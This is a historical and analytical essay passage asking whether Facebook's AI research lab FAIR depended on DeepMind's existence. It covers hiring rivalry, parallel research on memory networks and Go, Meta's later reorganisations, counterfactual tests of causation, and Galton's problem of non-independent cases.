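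It is less clear how much of the ambition was Zuckerberg's own. By LeCun's account, Zuckerberg was asking for a lab with very ambitious goals before LeCun had agreed to run it. He could have got the idea from LeCun in their earlier conversations, from Google, or from Hassabis over dinner that autumn. Hassabis came away from the dinner unimpressed. Yet Zuckerberg told LeCun to build the best AI research lab in the world within about three months of that dinner, and perhaps before it. Either Hassabis misjudged Zuckerberg, or their conversation influenced Zuckerberg more than Hassabis could see at the time.

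## The rivalry with Google and DeepMind after 2013

In December 2013, the month Facebook announced its lab, LeCun offered a job to Koray Kavukcuoglu, a DeepMind researcher who had written papers with him at New York University. Hassabis reacted by pressing Google to close its purchase of DeepMind.

He had good reason to worry about losing people. In MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), Bengio estimated that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students, and that about a dozen worked at DeepMind. Bengio thought this was the main reason Google bought the company. If LeCun had hired two or three of the dozen before the sale, Google would have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for a noticeably weaker team.

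Kavukcuoglu stayed at DeepMind, but Facebook's lab had influenced the company before the lab had published a paper or taken the name FAIR. Its influence was probably small, since Page had approached Hassabis in June and Google had been negotiating for months.

The offer is ambiguous evidence about Facebook's motives. Facebook may have made the offer because it still wanted DeepMind's people after failing to buy the company, but the head of any new lab would start by calling researchers he already knew.

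### Two papers on memory, October 2014

Ten months later, the two labs published closely related inventions within a week of each other. Neural networks of the time kept what they had read in an internal state too small to hold the details of a long story. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014), posted from FAIR's New York office on 15 October, gave a network a separate memory that it could search.

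Their program stored each sentence of a story in its own slot. To answer "Where is the milk now?", it scored every stored sentence and picked the most relevant, "Joe left the milk". It then searched again, using both the question and that sentence, and found "Joe travelled to the office". From these it answered "office".

The researchers tested the program on stories from a simple simulation in which four characters carried three objects around five rooms. On the hardest questions, it was right 99.9 percent of the time with two searches and 44.4 percent with one. The best standard network they tried scored 29 percent. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the researchers had shown their program which sentences mattered during training, and a standard network could not easily use that information.

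DeepMind's paper, *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), followed on 20 October. It also gave a network a memory it could read and write. The usual training method could adjust all the system's parts together, and the system learned simple procedures such as copying and sorting from examples. In a later version of their paper, Weston and colleagues pointed out that they had posted first and that the two projects had different aims. DeepMind's memory had 128 locations, while Facebook's held up to 14 million sentences. Weston's team conceded that DeepMind's tasks needed a more complex model, but added that programmers already knew how to solve those tasks and did not know how to handle real language.

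LeCun told TNW in 2020 that DeepMind had posted its paper three days after Facebook's to avoid being completely scooped. The submission records show a gap of more than five days. Nobody could have invented and tested such a system even in that time, so Facebook's paper could have affected only when DeepMind published. A blog post about the Facebook paper, *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015* (2016), likewise concluded that the two labs seemed to have worked independently.

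FAIR's researchers came to the idea through their own work. Weston and Bordes had already used a simulated world to study language in a paper published in 2010, the year Hassabis founded DeepMind. They also tested their network on general-knowledge questions, which it answered by searching the 14 million stored statements. Zuckerberg had described a similar problem to investors in October 2013, when he wanted software that could answer questions from everything people had posted. Although DeepMind was doing nearly the same thing, this project looks among the least like a reaction to DeepMind of any at FAIR.

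### The contest over Go

DeepMind's influence is easier to see in Go, a board game with so many possible moves that no computer can search them all. In 2015 Facebook and DeepMind were both trying to build a program that could beat the best human players.

Facebook's program was called Darkforest. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) treated the board as a 19-by-19 image and trained a 12-layer convolutional network on records of human games. They trained it to predict the next three moves, whereas most earlier networks of this kind predicted only the next one. This barely improved its accuracy at predicting the next move, but it raised the network's win rate against Pachi, a free Go program, by 10 to 15 percentage points.

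The network alone reached the rank of 3 dan on KGS, a Go website. Amateur ranks go up to 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale above that. Tian and Zhu then added a search that plays out many possible continuations of the game before choosing a move. This raised the program to 5 dan, about level with the best programs other than DeepMind's. In January 2016 a version running on 64 graphics processors came third in a KGS tournament for computers. Tian and Zhu wrote that it would have come first if a time-management bug had not made it lose a game it was winning.

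DeepMind's AlphaGo was far stronger. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced in *AlphaGo* on 27 January that the program had won 499 of 500 games against other leading programs. In October 2015 it had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none, the first time a computer had beaten a professional.

Both networks predicted human moves correctly about 57 percent of the time, so this did not explain the gap. DeepMind then had its network play thousands of games against itself and adjusted it to favour the moves that led to wins. It used such games to train a second network to estimate who would win from a given position, so that the search did not have to play every line through to the end. Darkforest had no second network and learned only from human games. Tian and Zhu mentioned some related training methods as possible future work.

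Zuckerberg had posted about Facebook's program earlier on the day of DeepMind's announcement. According to the British Go Association's *Mark Zuckerberg (of Facebook natch) posts about Go*, he wrote that "We're getting close" and that Facebook had built the program in six months. *No Go*, by the Guardian's humorous technology column HAL 90210 (2016), noted that Google's news came ten hours later and suggested that he had tried to draw attention away from DeepMind. An unnamed source told Business Insider's *Google's British AI startup beat Facebook* (2016) that people on Facebook's AI team had heard rumours of the announcement. If the source was right, Facebook probably timed its publicity to respond to DeepMind.

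Facebook's Go program, Darkforest, began playing in public on 31 August 2015, five weeks before DeepMind's AlphaGo played Fan Hui behind closed doors. AlphaGo's success therefore cannot have prompted Facebook to take up the game.

DeepMind's earlier research helped Tian and Zhu, who built on a 2015 paper by Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver. All four were also among the 20 people who wrote the AlphaGo paper. But Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey had also published a neural network for Go that year, and Tian and Zhu cited both papers for the basic idea. Without DeepMind's work, they could have started from Clark and Storkey's system, which was weaker and would have needed more improvement.

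Facebook put far less effort into Go than DeepMind did. Zuckerberg mentioned one researcher in his post, Yuandong Tian. Tian and his co-author trained their network on a single machine with four graphics cards. If Facebook had set up FAIR to beat DeepMind at its own kind of research, it would presumably have assigned more people to the most famous contest between them.

FAIR followed DeepMind much more openly two years later. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, wrote that they had started the project "Inspired by DeepMind's work". They wanted to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself Go, and give the code away. Their program won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players, and *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reported a 20–0 record against leading professionals.

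FAIR's Go project would not have existed without DeepMind, at least not in that form. But it began more than four years after FAIR's founding, and scientists often reproduce each other's results. Cai (2019), in *Facebook Open-Sources Improved Go Bot and Huge Game Library*, reported that even here the labs had different goals. DeepMind saw its self-taught programs as a step towards AGI, while the FAIR project aimed for software that could learn as efficiently as people do.

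### Staff, pay and size

Deep-learning researchers were highly paid before FAIR had hired many of them. In January 2014 MIT Technology Review quoted Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, comparing deep-learning experts' seven-figure salaries to those of some first-year NFL quarterbacks. The article named Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft as Google's rivals for talent. Bengio, who stayed at his university, said he did not think earning ten times more would make him happier.

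Rob Fergus, who helped LeCun start FAIR and later ran its New York office, said in 2018 that "we have huge battles with [Google] for the best talent," a remark Business Insider quoted from Wired. That September he said that nearly everyone FAIR offered a job to also had an offer from a company such as Google, Amazon or Intel, according to a CNBC report carried by NECN, a New England news channel. The report also said that top researchers at FAIR and DeepMind sometimes earned around $1 million a year. Fergus later moved to DeepMind and built a team for it in New York.

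DeepMind was thus one of several competitors. FAIR recruited from the others too, and The Register (2015) reported that FAIR's new staff that spring included former Microsoft employees and established academics. Without DeepMind, FAIR would still have been bidding against Google, which had started paying such prices when it bought DNNresearch. FAIR might have found hiring a little easier, or a little harder if DeepMind's dozen experts had all been working at Google already.

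Published headcounts for the two labs are rough, and reporters may have counted different kinds of staff. The FAIR figures below come from Popular Science, Quartz, *AI research unit at Facebook to double by 2020* (Dosu, 2018), the CNBC report, and LeCun's recollection of the team he found on arrival.

| Date | FAIR | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | About 12 | About 50 |
| 2015 | About 45 | No comparable figure |
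| January 2018 | About 100 | No comparable figure |
| October 2018 | 180 to 200 | More than 700 |
| About 2021 | Fewer than 400 | About 1,000 |

DeepMind had about four times as many people as FAIR in both January 2014 and late 2018. Facebook could have afforded to match DeepMind's headcount but was evidently not trying to. Health Imaging's *Facebook to double size of AI research staff by 2020* relayed an explanation from Forbes that FAIR hired only the very best people and there were not many of them. The explanation flatters FAIR, and DeepMind was growing faster while hiring from the same small field.

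Facebook also had an Applied Machine Learning group, which applied research to its products, so FAIR did not need to employ everyone who worked on AI at the company. FAIR's staff numbers exclude this group, just as DeepMind's exclude Google Brain.

Competition with DeepMind affected where FAIR grew. Facebook chose Paris over London for its first European lab after studying how much talent was available. LeCun told TNW that continental Europe was "completely open", with essentially no ambitious laboratory doing fundamental research in AI. TNW credited DeepMind with helping to make London a centre for AI, so DeepMind was probably a large part of why London was harder to recruit in. The Paris lab opened in 2015 and became one of FAIR's largest. Facebook eventually opened a London lab too, and listed it among FAIR's locations on FAIR's fifth anniversary.

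The rivalry also gave FAIR a reason to keep publishing its research openly. When recruiting candidates, Fergus told them that FAIR had close relationships with universities and with Facebook's product teams, and that it released the code for most of its papers. CNBC noted that DeepMind had not always released its code. In September 2013, before it had a lab, Facebook had promised to publish its research, so it did not adopt the policy to compete with DeepMind. But if FAIR had later dropped the policy, it would have lost one of its best arguments for persuading candidates to choose it over a larger lab.

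### Research FAIR chose for itself

Most of what FAIR became known for had little to do with DeepMind. DeepMind specialised in reinforcement learning, while LeCun preferred self-supervised learning, in which a system creates its own training tasks from raw data and so needs no rewards or human labels. He compared it to how babies learn by observing and interacting with the world, and thought it could give machines the common sense they lacked. By 2020 Facebook was using the method to detect hate speech and translate languages.

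He had reasons to like this approach before FAIR existed. Hinton had argued for learning without labels around 2005, and Ranzato, LeCun's former student, had worked on the YouTube experiment at Google. If FAIR inherited its main research idea, it came from the academics who had kept neural network research going, some of whom Google had also hired.

FAIR's software tools also reflected Facebook's needs. One of them, FAISS, quickly found similar items in very large collections, which helped Facebook recommend Instagram posts and catch slightly altered extremist videos. A company with billions of photos and posts would have wanted this regardless of what DeepMind was doing.

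Facebook (2018) wrote that FAIR's researchers had "the freedom to control their own agenda". FAIR's projects make this believable, even though companies often say it about their labs. Some researchers chose games, as DeepMind's did, and FAIR later produced software that could beat top players at Diplomacy, a strategy game. Others worked on translation or computer vision. A lab whose main purpose was to respond to DeepMind would probably have had a narrower programme.

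Competition with DeepMind influenced FAIR's choice of Paris, some of its work on Go, and perhaps its pay, but there is little sign that it determined the lab's research as a whole. Facebook could still have founded FAIR in reaction to DeepMind and then let its scientists work on what they liked. But if Zuckerberg wanted a substitute for DeepMind in 2013, either he did not ask for a lab that worked the same way or LeCun did not build one.

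### Meta's turn to general intelligence

Meta reacted to a rival much more clearly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 it set up a separate group to build chatbots, and it combined that group with FAIR in January 2024. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, described the reorganisation as a bid to catch up to OpenAI and others. He noted that it echoed Google's 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, which was also a response to OpenAI and its partner, Microsoft.

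Zuckerberg now said that Meta's next services would require "full general intelligence". This was a change for the company, although LeCun had wanted human-level AI from the beginning. Kahn wrote that AGI had never been the company's main concern, and that its product teams mostly wanted software for specific tasks, such as tagging friends in photos. Jerome Pesenti, who led Meta's AI work until the summer of 2022, had called AGI "technobabble".

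Zuckerberg talked about general intelligence partly to recruit researchers. He told The Verge that he thought it was important to do so because many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. He had faced a similar difficulty in 2013, when an ordinary job at Facebook was not enough to attract LeCun. Both times, an ambitious goal helped him hire people who had other choices, so his stated goals do not reliably show what he wanted the technology for.

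In June 2025 Zuckerberg went further and put FAIR, the product teams and a new research group into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org* that his memo named 11 researchers hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI had also brought in Alexandr Wang to lead the division. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it felt as if someone was "breaking into our home".

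Both OpenAI and Google seem to have prompted this step. Smith (2025) wrote in *The rise of Yann LeCun* that Zuckerberg had turned towards releasing language models and products quickly, particularly after Meta's Llama 4 model lagged behind the two companies' models. DeepMind was by then Google's main AI lab, so Meta was competing with it again, this time over chatbots.

LeCun's departure had more to do with a disagreement inside Meta. He did not believe that large language models would ever reason and plan as people do, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the world works from video and other spatial data. He also had to report to Wang after the reorganisation. In November 2025 Smith relayed a Financial Times report that LeCun planned to leave and start a company to pursue this work. Former employees had told Fortune earlier that year that FAIR was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured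 its commercial teams, and Smith noted that Meta had cut about 600 positions from its AI division in October. Rivals contributed only indirectly to his departure, in that Meta had changed its priorities largely because of them.

This later history is a better case for dependence than FAIR's founding is. Habryka and Pace counted OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind as labs that people worried about AI had helped to create, and Meta spent 2023 to 2025 trying to catch up with or hiring from all three. DeepMind may have influenced Meta more through OpenAI than directly. Business Insider reported that Musk said he founded OpenAI to prevent a monopoly over AI, and that he specifically mentioned DeepMind. None of this can explain Facebook's decision to found FAIR in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed.

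## Whether Facebook would have built the lab without DeepMind

To decide whether one event caused another, courts usually ask whether the second would have happened but for the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this "but for" test by far the dominant one in the criminal and injury law of Britain and the United States. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. For FAIR, the question is whether Facebook would have founded the lab if DeepMind had not existed.

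Answering this question means imagining a world that differs from the real one only in the missing event and its consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis normally held the past fixed until just before the event. Facebook's bid for DeepMind and its founding of FAIR could both have come from something earlier, such as Zuckerberg's excitement about convolutional networks. If so, under Lewis's rule he would still have been excited without the bid, and that excitement could still have led to a lab. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the missing bid that he was never excited and so would not have founded FAIR.

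### Where the test misleads

The test goes wrong when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. If two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it at the same moment, removing just one would not save the house. The test therefore implies that neither fire destroyed it, a conclusion courts reject.

The counterfactual test also fails when one cause acts before another can. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though Billy's rock would have broken it otherwise.

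Facebook could have founded FAIR because of DeepMind even if it would have built a lab anyway. Losing DeepMind could have pushed Zuckerberg to found the lab in late 2013, when Google's lead would otherwise have pushed him to do so by the following summer.

These problems make the test a poor definition of "cause", but it still suits the argument from FAIR, which is about what would have happened without certain people. Under this test, evidence that DeepMind influenced Zuckerberg isn't enough to settle the matter, because he may have had DeepMind in mind when he founded FAIR and still have been ready to found it for other reasons.

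Lewis later widened his theory to cover when and how an event happens as well as whether it does. In an earlier example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affects when the fire happens, but most people would not say it causes the fire. Similarly, DeepMind could have affected FAIR's founding date, size or form without being the reason Facebook had a lab.

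### Three alternative histories

"Without DeepMind" is vague because it doesn't specify what would have happened instead. Courts face the same problem when someone destroys a ship's life preserver and a sailor drowns. Whether the sailor would have drowned "but for" that act depends on whether the preserver would otherwise have been on deck or lost in heavy seas. DeepMind's case has three natural alternatives: nobody founds the company, it exists but is not for sale, or Facebook succeeds in buying it.

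Each percentage in the table is an estimate of the chance that, by the end of 2015, Facebook would have had its own long-term research lab, separate from its product teams and from DeepMind, and strong enough to compete with the best labs. The estimates are rough judgements from the record, and another reader could reasonably differ by ten points or more on any of them.

| History | Chance of a lab like FAIR | Date | Size | Form |
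|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody founds DeepMind | About 85 percent | The same, or up to a year later | Similar, perhaps smaller at first | Much the same if LeCun runs it |
| DeepMind is not for sale | About 90 percent | Within a few months of the real date | Similar, perhaps larger | Much the same |
| Facebook buys DeepMind | About 50 percent | The same, if the hiring of LeCun was well advanced | Smaller | Probably a junior partner to DeepMind |

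Without DeepMind, Facebook would still have seen the image-recognition contest, the cat detector, Google's purchase of Hinton's company, and Google's use of deep learning to sharply cut the error rate of its voice recognition. Salon's reprint lists that last result among the achievements Facebook was following. Facebook also had some reason to think it would be good at this work. Narayanan, the engineering manager, said it could draw on its recent work on hardware and software for very large data sets, because training big networks was "both a software and a hardware problem".

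So the eight-person AI Group would very probably have existed. It is less certain that it would have led to a research lab. LeCun told The Daily Beast that after seeing Ranzato's results, Zuckerberg "decided maybe it was time to create a research lab", and that AI might be the right subject for it. If LeCun's wording is accurate, Zuckerberg first thought of having a research lab and then of devoting it to AI. That would be natural for a company that was almost ten years old, profitable and able to afford projects that wouldn't pay off quickly. LeCun was speaking casually, though, so the order of his phrases is weak evidence.

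The main reason to doubt that Facebook would have built the lab anyway is its long resistance to this kind of research, which Schroepfer described to Fortune (2020). Having held out until 2013, it might have held out for several more years. But the best-known researchers were unlikely to accept an ordinary product job, as Facebook had found when LeCun turned it down, and the company would increasingly have needed their work. In 2020, LeCun told TNW, "You take AI out of Facebook, and basically the services crumble." Facebook could have met some of that need with engineers alone, which is why the estimate is 85 percent and not higher.

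Without DeepMind, FAIR would probably have been about the same size in its early years. Popular Science reported that in 2015 it had about 20 people in New York, a similar number in Menlo Park and about five in Paris. LeCun had made a New York office a condition of joining, and Facebook already had its headquarters in Menlo Park. Only the location of the European office could clearly have been different, since Facebook first planned it for London and might have kept to that plan if DeepMind had not been there.

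Supposing that DeepMind was not for sale separates the effect of the failed bid from the effect of DeepMind's existence. Someone else would have had to fund DeepMind after Thiel stopped. The *Book review* judges that this was possible but hard, and points to the money OpenAI and Anthropic later raised as independent companies. Facebook would then have missed whatever it learned from the negotiations about what a good research team costs and wants. It might also have bargained harder with LeCun.

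On the other hand, an independent DeepMind would have been easier to hire from. Other companies were offering its researchers three times their pay, and LeCun tried to hire Kavukcuoglu in the month Facebook announced the lab. Without Google's money to keep them, a few researchers might have gone to FAIR, which would have made the lab a little stronger at the start.

A successful bid would have changed much more. In Fortune's video clip *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy DeepMind* (2024), Zuckerberg connected the failed bid to FAIR's character. "Because we didn't end up having this closed lab," he said, Facebook got "all these academic folks", who laid the foundation for its habit of releasing its work openly.

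He was probably right about the academics. If Facebook had owned DeepMind, it would have had at least 50 researchers in London under a founder who believed in secluded teams, and less need to give a New York professor a free hand. He was only partly right about openness, because Facebook had promised in September 2013 to publish its research, apparently before it lost DeepMind.

FAIR might still have existed if Facebook had bought DeepMind. Google kept DeepMind and Google Brain as separate teams for nine years after the purchase, so a large company can run two AI labs. The outcome also depends on when Facebook would have won the bidding. The sale to Google became public seven weeks after Facebook announced its lab. If Facebook had won then, it would already have hired LeCun, and Zuckerberg would have had to decide whether to keep the two labs apart, merge them or let LeCun go back to his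 university. If Facebook had won in October, it might never have made LeCun an offer he would accept. Nobody knows which date is right, so an even chance that FAIR would have existed is a fair estimate.

### The case for dependence

In September 2013 Facebook had eight people working on deep learning, and it had recently been asking professors how to get into the field. By the second week of December it had hired LeCun and planned offices in three cities, and its chief executive was recruiting in person at an academic conference. LeCun told The Daily Beast that he wanted to make the lab "the world's most prominent lab in AI research". Facebook's attempt to buy DeepMind failed during or around this period.

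Losing DeepMind could explain why Facebook went from scattered recruiting to a lab with a famous head and a large budget. Zuckerberg had been prepared to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an AI team, and when Hassabis chose Google, the money was still available and Zuckerberg was still paying attention to AI. Facebook published no budget for FAIR, but the lab must have been expensive, because it was hiring researchers who could command enormous salaries. On this view, Facebook had been willing to hire a few good engineers, but it became willing to accept everything LeCun asked for only after the bid failed.

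Zuckerberg's own account is the best evidence for this case. After saying that DeepMind had gone to Google, he added, "So we kind of did it ourselves." He made the decision, so he knows more about it than LeCun or any biographer. The remark is also more believable because it doesn't make him look like a visionary.

Still, the remark was casual and came more than ten years later. "So" can mean "therefore" or "and then". He began the same answer by saying that Facebook started its AI work with FAIR, and only then brought up DeepMind.

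Even if he meant "therefore", he was comparing building a lab with buying one. Losing DeepMind can explain why Facebook chose to build without explaining why it wanted a lab at all. Some philosophers think that all claims about causes involve a contrast of this kind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man throws potassium salts into a fire, and the flame turns purple and ignites a nearby object. The salts caused the flame to be purple rather than yellow, but they did not cause the object to catch fire rather than not catch fire.

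If nobody had founded DeepMind, Facebook couldn't have bought it and would still have had to build a lab itself. Zuckerberg's remark is therefore good evidence that FAIR would have been different, or wouldn't have existed, if the bid had succeeded. It is much weaker evidence that FAIR depended on DeepMind's existence, as the objection to the argument from FAIR requires.

The objection works only if DeepMind made Facebook want a lab, or want one much more. Zuckerberg may have met a company whose founders talked about general intelligence, noticed that Page was eager to own it, and concluded that Facebook needed something similar. But LeCun had the same ambition, and he was also talking to Zuckerberg that autumn.

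### The case against dependence

Google's hiring of Hinton was reason enough for Facebook to act. The hiring was public by March 2013, came just after a famous result on photographs, and within the year had given Google's social network a photo search that Facebook lacked. Lawrence, who knew several of the people involved, explained the lab by that hiring alone. He also noted in The Conversation that Amazon, Yahoo, Microsoft, Baidu and the Russian search company Yandex were at the conference where Facebook announced the lab. Facebook could therefore see at least half a dozen competitors for the same researchers besides DeepMind.

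Facebook had also begun to act on this. By September it had a team, a recruit from Google Brain and a stated plan to do general research and publish it. That plan already included much of what made FAIR unusual for the company, though on a tiny scale.

Facebook's bid for DeepMind counts against the idea that it founded FAIR because it lost DeepMind. Facebook must already have wanted a research team when it made the bid, so Hassabis's refusal can't have created that wish.

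This last argument is good but incomplete, because Facebook may have wanted an AI lab only after noticing DeepMind. That is quite plausible if Facebook became interested in DeepMind at the end of 2012, but unlikely if its interest began in autumn 2013, the better-supported date, because it already had the AI Group by then.

Olson's account suggests that Facebook may have wanted DeepMind's staff to work on the news feed, with no research lab in mind. In that case, the bid shows only that Facebook wanted good engineers. However, Zuckerberg remembers DeepMind as a "closed lab" he might have had, and by October he was telling investors about world-class research.

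None of this proves that the group of eight would have become a lab without DeepMind. There is strong evidence that Google influenced Facebook's decision to take up deep learning, but weaker evidence that it influenced the decision to build a research lab for it. LeCun's refusal to take an ordinary job partly explains the choice of a lab, and the company's age and wealth explain a little more.

### Whether DeepMind had pushed Google

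Someone who thinks Facebook would not have built the lab without DeepMind can reply that Google was not an independent influence. If DeepMind had made Google try harder, and Facebook was chasing Google, then Facebook was also reacting indirectly to DeepMind.

The dates mostly suggest that DeepMind did not prompt Google's move into deep learning. Ng and Dean began Google Brain in 2011 because bigger networks worked better, and no account of its origins mentions DeepMind. Hinton was already spending time at Google in 2012, before the ImageNet contest. Baidu was Google's serious rival in the auction for his company.

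Seeing DeepMind's Atari program could have made Page more willing to pay for Hinton, if he saw it before the auction in December 2012. Metz and colleagues describe the demonstration before they turn to the auction, but they give no date for it. However, Google's own engineers had worked with Hinton that summer and could judge his value for themselves. Mallaby dates Page's approach to DeepMind to June 2013, half a year after the auction.

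DeepMind strengthened Google from January 2014, but Facebook had already announced FAIR by then. Google's gain could therefore have affected only the lab's later growth, pay and recruiting.

The reply also leaves out where DeepMind's people would otherwise have worked. If DeepMind hadn't existed, some of its dozen or so deep-learning experts would probably have joined Google Brain well before 2014, putting Google further ahead when Facebook was deciding what to do.

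### Existence, date, size and form

FAIR's existence probably did not depend on DeepMind. For cases where outcomes are uncertain, Lewis asked whether an event would have been much less likely without its supposed cause. The result for FAIR is slightly surprising, because DeepMind could also have prevented the lab.

Suppose that in early 2013 Facebook had a one-in-three chance of eventually buying DeepMind. Suppose also that the chance of FAIR was 50 percent if Facebook succeeded and 95 percent if it failed, because failure would spur it on. The overall chance of FAIR was then (1/3 × 50) + (2/3 × 95), or 80 percent, compared with about 85 percent without DeepMind. The difference is far too small to trust, but the calculation shows that DeepMind could have made FAIR more likely after the bid failed without making it more likely overall.

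This result depends most on the 85 percent figure. Someone who takes Facebook's reluctance more seriously might put it at 60 percent, and DeepMind would then have raised the chance of FAIR by 20 percentage points. A much lower figure would mean believing that Facebook could still refuse to offer any of the field's leaders a research lab after Google, Microsoft and Baidu had spent another two years hiring them.

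DeepMind probably had a small effect on when the lab was founded. Competition to buy the company may have made Zuckerberg hurry, and hiring LeCun might otherwise have taken until 2014. A delay of more than a year seems unlikely, because the AI Group was already working and Google was already using the technology in its products.

DeepMind seems to have had little effect on how large FAIR grew in its first two years. In 2015 the lab was still smaller than DeepMind had been when Google bought it. If Facebook had been determined to replace a lost team at once, it would probably have hired faster.

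The lab's form depended heavily on Facebook failing to buy DeepMind. If the bid had succeeded, Facebook's main lab would probably have been in London, more secretive, and devoted to reinforcement learning. But the lab would have taken much the same form if DeepMind had never existed, because LeCun brought the New York office, the academics and the approach to research with him.

### The refused safety conditions

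Worry about AI could also have helped to create FAIR, because it led DeepMind's founders to want an independent board. If the talks ended because Zuckerberg refused the board, that worry prevented Facebook from buying DeepMind, and Facebook still needed a lab.

The safety conditions prevented a sale that might have prevented FAIR, a pattern philosophers and lawyers call double prevention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer. Courts often treat that person as a cause of the drowning. So the safety conditions can in principle count as a cause of FAIR, if the facts support it.

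Three things would have to be true. First, Hassabis would have sold to Facebook if he had not wanted the board. That is doubtful, because he reportedly thought that Zuckerberg did not understand AI's importance, and Page had approached him first. The *Book review* adds that he chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power. This explanation comes up in a discussion of Musk's rival offer, but it would also have counted against Facebook unless Facebook could make the same promise. A 40 percent chance of a sale to Facebook seems generous enough.

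The second condition is that buying DeepMind would have stopped Facebook from founding FAIR, which has about an even chance. The third is that the demand for a board came from worry about catastrophic AI, rather than from Suleyman's broader distrust of corporate promises or the founders' wish to run their own research. These motives are hard to separate in a board meant to oversee AGI, so this also has roughly an even chance. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

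Ten percent is not negligible, but it can't just be added to the chance that Facebook built FAIR in reaction to DeepMind. The safety conditions mattered only because Facebook could try to buy DeepMind. If DeepMind existed because of people who worried about AI, those people created a company whose purchase might have made FAIR unnecessary, and then helped keep Facebook from buying it. The threat to FAIR and the removal of that threat would then have the same source, as in the example of the boulder and the hiker.

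The path therefore matters most if Hassabis would have founded DeepMind even without the worried people. In that world, he might not have insisted on safety conditions, Facebook might have bought his company, and LeCun might have stayed at New York University. Facebook would still have had a leading AI lab because Zuckerberg wanted one, and nobody's fear of AI would have helped create it.

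## How much FAIR's founding counts as evidence about other labs

Facebook would probably have built a lab without DeepMind, but FAIR is also used to support a wider claim, that leading AI labs in general would have appeared even if nobody had been worried about AI. FAIR is a single case, and it arose among companies that watched one another and hired one another's people, so it counts for less than an independent case would. Anthropologists call this lack of independence between cases Galton's problem.

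### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical study of marriage customs, published as *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889). He had records of roughly 350 peoples and counted how often one custom occurred alongside another. More than thirty of the peoples named parents after their children, so a missionary in Africa with a daughter called Mary became "father of Mary". Among 22 of them, husbands also lived with their wives' families, and chance would have produced about 11 such cases. Tylor inferred that causes common to all mankind linked the two customs.

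Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, was in the audience and objected that peoples also borrow customs from their neighbours and inherit them from shared ancestors. If ten of the 22 peoples descended from one group that already had both customs, those ten would be a single case. The journal that published Tylor's paper also printed Galton's *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889). *Parasites and politics* (2018) reports that he described customs from a common source as duplicate copies of the original.

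The problem is still common. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (2023) reports that a search of titles and abstracts for "cross-national" found more than 13,000 publications. The standard method in such research treats each nation as a separate data point, although neighbouring nations often resemble each other for historical reasons.

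AI labs can be related in both of the ways Galton described, by borrowing and by common descent. Facebook may have borrowed the idea of a lab from DeepMind or Google. Its lab also shared an intellectual ancestor with its competitors in Hinton, under whom both LeCun and Ranzato had worked.

Only DeepMind's influence on Facebook could directly undermine the argument from FAIR. As far as anyone has reported, Hinton's work on neural networks did not depend on people worried about AI, so Facebook could have learned from it even if there had been no such people. But because Google, Baidu and Facebook all drew on Hinton's work, they are not three independent tests of how companies behave.

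Statisticians roughly correct for this by counting *n* cases with an average correlation of *c* as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*c*] independent cases. With a made-up correlation of 0.5, four labs would count as 4 / 2.5, or 1.6, independent cases, and a hundred labs would count as slightly less than two.

### A worked example

The same reasoning can show how much FAIR's founding should change someone's mind. Suppose large technology companies either tend to found AI labs without help from people worried about AI or rarely do. The numbers here are illustrative. If companies tend to found such labs, Facebook has a 0.8 chance of founding one for its own reasons, which include wanting to catch up with Google. If they rarely do, the chance is 0.2. Let *r* be the chance that a rival like DeepMind would have prompted Facebook to found a lab if its own reasons had not been enough.

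Facebook ends up without a lab only if its own reasons fall short and no such rival prompts it. If companies tend to found labs, the chance of this is 0.2 × (1 − *r*), so the chance of a lab is 1 − 0.2(1 − *r*). If they rarely do, the chance of a lab is 1 − 0.8(1 − *r*). Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the lab is if the claim about companies is true than if it is false:

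[1 − 0.2(1 − *r*)] / [1 − 0.8(1 − *r*)]

| *r* | Chance of a lab if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80 percent |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60 percent |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.92 | About 1.07 | 52 percent |

FAIR's founding is weaker evidence for the claim if another cause was strong enough that Facebook would have started a lab whether or not the claim was true. Similarly, a doctor learns little from a test that comes back positive for nearly every patient, sick or well.

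This calculation uses only the fact that the lab exists, and anyone who also knows how it came about can make a better estimate. Tylor, for example, learned something by investigating one people's history that he could not have learned by adding another people to his tables. Some Australian peoples strictly avoided the wife's relatives even though the wife moved to her husband's home, which did not fit his theory. He guessed that husbands there had recently lived with their wives' families, and wrote to Alfred Howitt, an authority on Australia. Howitt replied with an account of husbands in Queensland who did so.

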